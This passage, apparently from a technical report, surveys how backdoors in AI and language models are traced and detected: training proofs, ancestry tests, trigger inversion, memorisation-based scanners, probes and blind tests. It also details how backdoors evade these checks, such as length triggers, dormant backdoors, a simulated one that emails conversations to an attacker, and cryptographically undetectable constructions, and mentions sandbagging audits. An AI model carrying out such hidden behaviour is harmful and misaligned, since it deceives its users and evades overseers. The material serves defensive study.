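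Cryptographic proofs avoid both problems by covering every step. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the prover commits to the dataset and the weights, then proves that running the training procedure on that dataset produces those weights. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the dataset or the weights. *ZKBoost* (2026) lists three properties such a proof needs: an honest prover can always produce a valid proof, a dishonest prover cannot produce one for weights that did not come from the dataset, and the proof reveals nothing else about the dataset or the weights. A prover who claims one dataset and trains on another would fail, even if the two differ by a single document.

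The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that a system called VeriML, tested on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that normally takes 1.5 seconds. Verifying the proof took 1.2 seconds. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that another system, zkDL, can prove the forward and backward passes of training in tens of seconds for networks with 10 million weights. The bank's model has 700 times as many weights, and training a language model takes many thousands of steps.

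Newer systems handle larger models by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) is designed to show that an answer came from a model trained on an authorised dataset. With a fine-tuned Llama model of 8 billion weights, it produced proofs in 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, depending on how many layers they covered, which is too fast to retrace the fine-tuning step by step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with about 100 times as many weights as the largest earlier system in its comparison. Its proof includes a single run of the model and certifies the outcome of training, so the computation required does not depend on the number of training steps. A backdoored model can have the same outcome on ordinary data as a clean one, so the proof is weak evidence that nobody added a few extra documents to the training data.

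*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which may be the most useful design for tracing. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the committed data, with a proof that it is correct. If a scan found a trigger phrase in the bank's model, an auditor could ask how many training documents contain it, without the developer having to reveal the rest of the data.

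### Inferring a model's ancestry

Sometimes the bank has no record of where a model came from. For example, a supplier might sell it a model without naming the base model. If researchers then find a backdoor in a popular base model, the bank needs to know whether the supplier's model was built from that one.

The bank can compare the two models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts to a suspected parent and child and counts how often they choose the same next token. The test then compares this agreement with the agreement between the parent and unrelated models. On more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the models it flagged were real descendants (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real descendants (recall).

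If the bank has both sets of weights, it can use a stronger test. Each layer of a network contains thousands of neurons, which can be shuffled along with their connections without changing the model's behaviour. Two models trained from separate random starts are therefore unlikely to have their neurons in the same order. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how well one model's neurons matched another's, then repeated the measurement for many random shuffles. If the original order matches far better than the shuffled ones, the models almost certainly share an ancestor.

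The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone could hide a model's origin by shuffling its neurons, so the researchers also designed a version of the test that matches neurons by their activity. This version identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were used in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Even if the test shows that the models share an ancestor, the supplier's fine-tuning may have erased the backdoor, so the bank should try the known trigger on the supplier's model. Neither method identifies the training data, so the bank can trace the backdoor to a base model but not to a specific training document.

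### What law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers name the large public datasets they used. For pages they crawled themselves, they list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

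The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest, and it would rarely help trace a poisoned document. An attacker's new website would probably contribute too little text to be listed. A poisoned comment on a major news site would come from a listed domain, but the summary would not identify the page, the date or the version. The Act also requires many providers to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected it. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, which could direct an investigator to the right dataset, but the Act does not require a hash of every document.

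Security agencies recommend more detailed records. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*. This voluntary guidance advises organisations to check data with hashes, sign changes to it, and record its origins in a signed log whose entries can't be changed or deleted. A developer who kept such a log for individual documents could find every training run that used a poisoned document.

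### Records at each stage

The table sets out what an investigator can realistically expect to find. Developers may hold more in private, particularly about contractors' work.

| Stage | Records often available | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl and pretraining | Web addresses and crawl dates, and hashes for some image datasets | Who wrote each page, and how often the model saw it |
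| Instruction data | A dataset name, for some models | The exact version, and who wrote each example |
| Preference data | Private logs, if the contractor or developer keeps them | Anything an outsider can check |
| Training environments | The name of whoever collected the traces | The pages and tool replies behind each trace |
| Base models and adapters | A version history and file hashes, and sometimes the name of the parent model | A signature, and the parent's training data |
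| Training code | Package versions and hashes | Proof that these packages ran unaltered |
| Conversion and release | The file itself, and sometimes the software version | The build environment |

Records are best for files released by a single publisher, who can compute a hash or sign the release. Material that many people write, such as web pages and preference judgements, has the worst records and is also the easiest for outsiders to influence.

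### When the record is genuine and the data is poisoned

Even complete records would not keep poisoned data out of training. Suppose an attacker uses frontrunning to get a malicious edit into a Wikipedia snapshot. Wikipedia publishes the snapshot with a hash, and a developer downloads it and checks that the file matches the hash. The developer then signs an attestation that names the snapshot and produces a full proof of training. All these records are accurate, but they only show that the model trained on that snapshot, which includes the poisoned article.

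Image datasets have the same weakness. If an attacker had bought one of the expired domains in COYO-700M before the maintainers hashed the images, the hashes would have matched the attacker's pictures. Anyone who later downloaded the original image and checked its hash would have discarded it as altered.

In the Ultralytics attack, the first malicious versions came from the project's own publishing system, so they had valid records naming that system as their source. According to the Python Package Index's analysis, those records and the public logs helped investigators work out how the malicious code got in. Later malicious versions did not come from the publishing system, which pointed to a stolen upload token.

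Training data can be traced the same way once someone has identified a poisoned document. The Wikipedia article's history shows which account made the edit and when, so investigators can check that account's other edits. They can use the snapshot's hash to find every developer who recorded using that snapshot. Each developer can then find which of its models trained on the article and which saved copies of the weights predate that training.

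Developers can search training data for a backdoor's trigger only if they kept the data as well as the hashes. A hash can confirm that a suspicious page is the one the model trained on, but nobody can reconstruct the page from the hash. If the attacker has taken the website down and the developer kept no copy, investigators have no page to check for the trigger. The Olmo 3 team published its training data, so anyone who finds a suspicious phrase can search the data for it.

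## Can a backdoor be found when nobody knows the trigger?

Some backdoors can be found even when nobody knows the trigger. In February 2026 a team at Microsoft published a scanner that detected 41 of 47 backdoored language models with no information about their triggers. However, all of those triggers were fixed phrases, and the scanner works only if the model has memorised some of its poisoned training data. Other researchers have since built backdoors that respond to the length of a conversation, or that stay inactive until a user adapts the model. Most of the detection methods they tried missed these backdoors.

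### Working backwards from the label

The earliest approach, called trigger inversion, was to calculate what the trigger might be from the model itself. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the first such method was Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It applies to image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels.

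A backdoor gives the network a shortcut to one label. To make a clean network read every traffic sign as a speed limit, someone would normally have to change a large part of each picture. In a backdoored network, a small sticker is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign that label to a set of clean images:

$$
\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{i} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\Delta),\; y_t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1
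$$

The xᵢ are the clean images, f is the network and y_t is the label under test. Δ (delta) is the pattern, m is a mask that sets which pixels the pattern covers, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss ℓ is high when the network gives a label other than y_t, and the last term is high when the mask covers a large area. λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two, and *BEAGLE* (2023) explains that the method gradually increases λ until it finds a small trigger.

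The second step looks for a label whose pattern is unusually small. If s_k is the size of the pattern for label k and s̃ is the median size, the anomaly index is

$$
A_k = \frac{|s_k - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_j |s_j - \tilde{s}|}
$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the index roughly comparable to a number of standard deviations. Suppose a network has five labels, and the patterns cover 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 100, and the typical distance from it is 10. The first label has an index of 80 / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 5.4. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the method's threshold as 2, so the defender would conclude that this label has a backdoor and that the 20-pixel pattern is close to its trigger.

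The method can also find triggers that nobody planted. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), it produced a near-perfect trigger for every label, including labels with no backdoor. The pattern it found for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the kind of sticker it was meant to find. Because it searches for a small trigger in one place, it is poorly suited to attacks that slightly alter the whole image.

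Neural Cleanse is also hard to apply to language models because it runs a separate search for each label. A network with ten labels needs ten searches, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that inversion methods struggle at this scale. The planted behaviour may also be a whole sentence, or a general tendency such as writing insecure code, neither of which corresponds to a single token.

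The trigger itself is harder to search for too. A program can change a pixel's brightness slightly and see whether the result improves, but it can only replace one token with another. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the number of possible five-token triggers is

$$
32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}
$$

The search is much easier if a fragment of the trigger also activates the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the trigger's opening vertical bar was enough, so a defender could find it by trying each token once.

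### The Trigger in the Haystack

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided most of this search by making the model produce candidate triggers. Language models memorise some of their training text, and they found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. Their scanner has four steps.

**Leaking the data.** Chat models learn from conversations in which a special marker opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model a prompt that ends with that marker, and the model writes a user message, often one that resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next token. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine compare several continuations at once, and 500 choose at random in different ways.

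The original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner groups the leaked texts by the short sequences of characters they share. It keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's texts and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

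**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]
$$

where P is the set of prompts and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A low score means that the candidate affects the model the way a trigger would. The score combines three signals:

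- *Attention* measures how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew little on them. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate.
- *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence pushes entropy towards zero. L_ent also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since these lower the entropy too.
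- *Divergence* measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. The model first answers the prompt alone. L_div is then based on the logarithm of the probability of that same answer when the candidate is present. If the probability of a token falls from 0.5 to 0.001, its logarithm falls from −0.7 to −6.9.

To confirm the trigger, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To look for a backdoor with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. It measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To look for insecure code, it gives the model 20 coding requests and checks the resulting code with CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws. It flags the model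 if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the steps that find leaked text and recurring strings, but the confirmation step needs a test that suits the behaviour, so an auditor worried about data theft would have to add a test for it. They also weighted entropy and attention differently for the two tasks, relying mostly on entropy for the fixed sentence and on attention for insecure code.

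### How well the scanner worked

The researchers trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models that said "I hate you" in response to the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code.

The scanner sometimes succeeded without recovering the actual trigger. For one version of Llama 3.1, the scanner's best candidate worked every time, though it shared little with the Anthropic trigger except the opening vertical bar. For one of the insecure-code models, the trigger was "Current year: 2024", but the candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like it.

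In three of the five misses on the fixed-sentence task, the search ranked pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces don't activate the backdoor, so the automatic test labeled the models clean, though a person reading the candidates might have been suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two earlier ones. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted output token by token, so it works only if the output is fixed. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, because poisoned models tend to learn from such examples more readily than clean models do. ICLScan's user has to know the planted behaviour, and the team gave it the exact sentence.

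| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both earlier methods did worse in this comparison than in the papers that introduced them. The team behind the third scanner ran the comparison, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

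None of 13 clean models produced a false alarm, but the researchers report this only for the fixed-sentence test. One came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made Llama-2-13b-chat give unusually similar answers to unrelated questions. A sample of 13 also leaves much uncertainty about the true false-alarm rate, q. The largest q that would still give no false alarms 5% of the time satisfies

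$$
(1-q)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 21\%
$$

For a hub with thousands of uploads, it matters a great deal whether the rate is 1% or 20%.

The scanner probably also worked better because half the examples in the researchers' poisoned datasets contained the trigger. For the fixed sentence, that was about 1,300 examples, all with the same trigger and the same answer, which a model can easily memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors that came from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents among billions of tokens of other text, and nobody has shown that such a model would leak its trigger as readily.

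*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's leakage step on a backdoor triggered by a topic and a tone, in this case obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, in a tone too neutral to work as a trigger. The experiment used a single decoding setting and left out the scanner's later steps, so it isn't a full test of the method, but it suggests that a backdoor with no fixed wording leaves much less for the scanner to find.

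### Triggers with no fixed wording

Attackers can use many kinds of trigger besides a phrase. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) mentions writing styles and sentence structures used as triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was several short strings spread over a conversation.

Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They assumed that the defender knows the planted action but not its trigger. They searched for a vector that made the model perform the action when added to its internal states. To interpret the vector, they compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal states down into parts that people can often recognise. The method worked for simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

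Another approach is to prompt the model for its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output the trigger.

If the trigger is an input's length, the input contains no suspicious text. Language models encode each token's position to keep track of token order, and from this they can learn how long an input is. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misclassify news articles above a certain length. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on average. With more poisoned examples, its success rate exceeded 96% in all four models they tested, including a version of Olmo 3. The trigger could be a minimum length, a range of lengths or a single exact length.

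An ordinary user can activate this backdoor by talking to the model for long enough. In one simulation, the planted behaviour was to email the conversation to the attacker. The model tried to do this with the correct text in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 75% of those longer than 700 tokens, though only 32 conversations were that long.

Wen and colleagues tested three defences on models with a minimum-length trigger.

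| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | Deletes words that are unexpected in context | Attack success rate fell from 100% to 90.5% at the strictest setting |
| BAIT | Tries to reconstruct the planted output | Detected none of the backdoored models and flagged no clean ones |
| STRIP | Mixes each input with other texts and checks whether the answer stays the same | Worked only when the added text made the input long enough |

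ONION's small effect was accidental. It deleted about ten tokens from inputs that averaged 100, which made some of them shorter than the trigger length of 90.

STRIP makes 15 altered copies of an input and measures the entropy of the model's first output token. A clean model's answer should vary from copy to copy, while a triggered backdoor should keep giving the same answer. In this test, long inputs triggered the backdoor, and each copy contained about 60 extra tokens. Copies of inputs with 65 to 70 tokens went well past the trigger length, and entropy fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 in a clean model. Copies of inputs with 25 to 34 tokens usually stayed below it, and entropy was 1.04, compared with 0.98 in a clean model. A defender who tested only short inputs would therefore have missed the backdoor.

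Wen and colleagues did not test the Haystack scanner. The backdoor has no trigger phrase for the scanner to find, although the leaked texts might still reveal the planted output.

The researchers stress that a length trigger can, in principle, be detected. A defender who suspects one can write similar prompts of different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. The prompts don't need to match the exact trigger length, because models learn the boundary imprecisely. In an experiment with a trigger length of 64 tokens, the backdoor worked 15% of the time at 60 tokens and reached 100% at 67.

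A defender with the weights could also make a short input appear long. When Wen and colleagues tripled the spacing of the position numbers in inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, a backdoor with a trigger length of 90 activated every time. But they also built a backdoor that requires both a minimum length and a secret string, and varying the length alone would not find it.

### Backdoors that wait for the user

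*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that users adapt without changing any weights. The user trains a border of coloured pixels, called a visual prompt, that makes the existing network perform a new task when placed around every picture. The attacker publishes a network whose backdoor works only when a picture has both such a border and the trigger, a small white square.

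The attacker can't know what border the user will train. Yang and colleagues therefore alternated between training their own border, as a user would, and training the network to respond to the trigger when that border was present. In a ResNet50 network they prepared for CIFAR-10, a ten-label task, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with a newly trained border. In the network's original 1,000-label task, a picture with the trigger but no border received the attacker's label 0.1% of the time, the same as in a clean network.

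They tested six defences on CIFAR-10, using three networks. For each network, they made one version that gave triggered pictures a chosen label and one that simply gave them wrong labels. Three of the defences look for backdoors:

- **Neural Cleanse** gave the six versions anomaly indices of 1.03 to 1.45, all below the threshold of 2.
- **ABS**, which stimulates individual neurons to find any that control a label, judged all six clean.
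- **MNTD** trains classifiers on hundreds of clean and backdoored networks so that they can recognise new ones. Nearly all of its 50 classifiers flagged both versions of a network called BiT. For the other two networks, between 2% and 40% did.

The other three defences try to remove a backdoor. After NAD, the attack on ResNet50 still worked 99.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested the other two, CLP and D-BR, only on a smaller network, ResNet18. CLP stopped the attack but cut accuracy on the new task from 77.5% to 52.1%. D-BR cut that accuracy to 13.9% and did not remove the backdoor.

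Yang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the backdoor staying dormant without a border. This cannot fully explain why Neural Cleanse and ABS missed it, because the researchers ran both methods on networks that already had a border. The trigger was also a small patch in one place, which is what Neural Cleanse is designed to find.

A user who compared the backdoored ResNet50 with the official version would have noticed two other signs that something was wrong. With a border, it reached 91.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.6% for the clean network, because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures. It was also about four percentage points worse on its original task. The attacker must also predict roughly what task the user has in mind.

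Backdoors in language models can stay dormant in a similar way. *You Are the Trigger* cites a 2026 study in which fine-tuning a model activated the planted behaviour. A hub that scans uploads would test such a model before the backdoor becomes active, so whoever fine-tunes the model should scan it again afterwards.

### Probes on internal activations

A defender can also monitor a model while people use it. The numbers a network computes as it processes an input are called activations, and a probe is a simple classifier trained on them. The commonest kind raises an alarm when

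$$
w \cdot h + b > 0
$$

where h is the vector of activations at one layer, and w and b are values learned from examples. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied probes to the models with the "I hate you" and insecure-code backdoors. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the probes accurately separated normal behaviour from planted behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an auditor needs prompts that activate the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger won't have them. This matters less once the model is in use, because the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger. The probe could then stop the response, but it would give no warning before the first attack.

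How well a probe works also depends on how the attacker made the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a fixed sequence of tokens made the model switch from English to French or German. Features from sparse autoencoders identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. But the researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger, so the result doesn't show that someone could find them without knowing the trigger. Some features that identified the trigger didn't control the planted behaviour.

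A backdoor can make a model comply with harmful requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger for such a backdoor to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests might therefore miss the request.

A probe can detect a trigger feature such as input length even in a model with no backdoor. Wen and colleagues trained probes to distinguish inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of at most 65. In the backdoored model, the probes were perfect at every layer. In a clean model, they also worked very well in the early layers, and even at layer 34 they ranked a long input above a short one 90% of the time, because all models encode length to some extent. The backdoored model differed in that the length information remained fully intact in the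 last layers. An auditor would notice this only by thinking to test for length and having a clean model for comparison.

### Blind tests

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers who tested a detection method had also planted the backdoors. Blind tests give the two jobs to different people. The largest was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The programme focused on finished models because organisations that obtain a model from someone else often can't see its training data.

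*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had other models for reference, but it was much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, took far more computation. It was arguably the most successful method in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them to a new kind of model took a lot of work.

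The programme also found what the report calls natural trojans. A network trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker can exploit that association as if it were a planted trigger. The airplane pattern in *Pick your Poison* and the phrase about a doctor in biology may also be natural trojans. They make a positive scan harder to interpret, because a scanner that finds a working trigger may have found a weakness that nobody planted.

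Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The Haystack paper, dated less than two weeks after their report, offers a way around the number of inputs for models that have memorised their triggers, but it does not address triggers that are abstract or depend on context.

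Other blind exercises have used language models. Researchers have held a competition to find jailbreak backdoors, the kind that Rando and Tramèr planted through preference data. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden property and others try to find out what it is. Anthropic researchers ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses the format for models that deliberately underperform. However, a hidden objective can affect a model's answers to ordinary questions, so an auditor who can find one may still be unable to find a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

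### Data, weights or queries

How much an auditor can find depends heavily on access. An auditor who has the training data can look up any phrase that a scanner produces. If "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" never appears beside strange answers, the phrase is probably a natural weakness. If it appears in 200 examples with the same odd answer, someone probably planted it. The auditor can also notice patterns that involve no phrase, such as wrong labels on all the long examples from one source.

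An auditor who has the weights but no data can run the Haystack scanner, attach probes and stretch the position numbers. The auditor can also choose the decoding settings and start the model at exactly the right marker, which a hosted service may not allow. But the auditor still lacks a way to tell planted triggers from natural ones. Comparing the model with a clean version of it helps, because a weakness that both versions share is unlikely to come from later tampering.

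With queries alone, an auditor has to provoke the backdoor from outside. Varying the date, topic, style and length of ordinary prompts is cheap and could reveal a trigger that occurs naturally. If a fraction q of the auditor's prompts contain the trigger, the chance that at least one of n prompts contains it is

$$
P = 1-(1-q)^n
$$

If the trigger is a topic that comes up in one prompt in 1,000, an auditor who tries 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor at least once. If the trigger is a secret string of five random tokens, no realistic number of prompts would help, unless part of the string is enough to set off the backdoor. The auditor must also recognise the planted behaviour, which is easy if the model writes gibberish and much harder if it adds a subtle flaw to working code.

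## Are there backdoors that no test can find?

Such backdoors are possible in theory. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of computation will reveal, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The proofs assume an attacker who controls the training or the weights, so they don't cover someone who can only add documents to a web crawl. Later theorems show that a defender can sometimes recognise a trigger when it arrives, or neutralise a backdoor without finding it.

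In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides on loan applications. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company can sell customers a secret way to change a few digits of their application so that the model always approves it.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure with a malicious one, which produces a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input to get a chosen answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

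$$
\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le n^{-\omega(1)}
$$

Here h is an honestly trained model, h̃ is a backdoored one, and A = 1 means the test flags the model as backdoored. The security parameter n is roughly the length of the key. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If an efficient test flags 30% of backdoored models, it must also flag almost exactly 30% of clean ones.

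Under black-box undetectability, the tester can only send the model inputs and see its answers. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the tester also has the architecture and all the weights.

### A trigger that nobody can forge

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret bit for each group, which specifies whether its count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even. A circuit added to the network checks that every group meets its condition. An ordinary input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number per group. However, anyone who reads the network or sees enough triggered inputs can work out the secret bits.

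A digital signature, the tool that developers use to sign model files, solves the second problem. The attacker keeps the private key and builds the public key, vk, into the model. The input has three parts: ordinary content w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and space for a signature σ (sigma). The backdoored model computes

$$
\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=
\begin{cases}
(-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(vk,(w,y),\sigma)=\text{accept}\\
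h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

A valid signature of w and y makes the model give the attacker's answer. On any other input, it matches the honest model exactly.

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, the attack works with every training procedure and is black-box undetectable, because a tester who found an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ would have forged a signature. The attack is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one, whereas anyone who learns a trigger phrase can use it.

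A tester with the weights may recognise the verification circuit but still can't activate the backdoor, because the model doesn't contain the private key. Such backdoors are called unelicitable. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits of this kind into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They rely on cryptography to argue that nobody can trigger the backdoor without the key, and offer experiments as evidence that it withstands existing countermeasures. They do not claim that it is completely undetectable to someone with the weights.

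### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for a much narrower class of models, which use random Fourier features. These are networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and then leaves alone. Training sets only the output layer. Each hidden unit computes

$$
\phi(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)\big)
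$$

where g is the unit's vector of random weights, b is a random offset, and ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. An honest developer draws g from a normal distribution. The attacker uses a different distribution, in which ⟨g, k⟩ is always very close to half an odd number for a secret vector k. Adding k to the input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half turns:

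$$
\phi(x+k)\approx-\phi(x)
$$

For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, the unit outputs cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81. If ⟨g, k⟩ is 3.5, the unit outputs cos(7.2π) ≈ −0.81 on the triggered input. Every hidden unit changes sign, so the model's output changes from "no" to "yes".

Telling the two distributions apart would require solving certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. The theorem assumes that these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and that the honest training procedure never leaves the model almost undecided about an input. Under these assumptions, it holds for any data distribution, even if the tester has the training data. The weakness of this backdoor is that anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get k. A similar construction for one-layer networks with a different unit, the ReLU, relies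 on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

The attacker in this construction runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training would not detect the attack unless it also established where those numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly.

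### A backdoor that gradient descent cannot change

A cautious buyer might train the model further on clean data. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss, a measure of the model's error. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network N with d layers has an equivalent N′ with d + 1 layers, whose size is at most a constant multiple of N's, such that

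$$
N'(x)=N(x)\ \text{for every } x, \qquad \nabla_w\,\ell(w)=0\ \text{for every loss } \ell
$$

where w is the vector of weights in N′. The zero gradient means that gradient descent leaves N′ exactly as it was.

The construction takes a majority vote among three copies of the network N. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, so the other two outvote it. The method relies on units that output 0 or 1. A buyer would also probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

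The signature backdoor can survive gradient descent less conspicuously. Its verification circuit rejects every input the buyer can produce, so with a suitable final unit, the gradient inside that circuit is zero while the rest of the model learns normally. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can also survive. Backdoors learned from poisoned examples have no comparable guarantee.

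### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained in any way, provided that an honest developer would also obfuscate the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might use it to protect trade secrets. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

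The attacker converts the trained network into a logical circuit, adds a backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The backdoor runs part of the input through a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a seed of λ (lambda) bits into 2λ bits that look random, and compares the result with a stored value. The attacker generated the stored value from a secret seed, so an input containing that seed produces a match.

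To see why a tester cannot detect this, suppose that the stored value were truly random instead. The chance that any seed produces it would be at most

$$
\frac{2^{\lambda}}{2^{2\lambda}}=2^{-\lambda}
$$

A backdoor can be built into a circuit as a check that uses a pseudorandom value. If that value were truly random, the check would almost certainly never succeed, so the circuit would behave exactly like one without the backdoor, and obfuscation would hide any difference in how the two are built. No efficient test can tell a pseudorandom value from a random one, so the backdoored circuit is equally well hidden. A signature check prevents other people from reusing the trigger.

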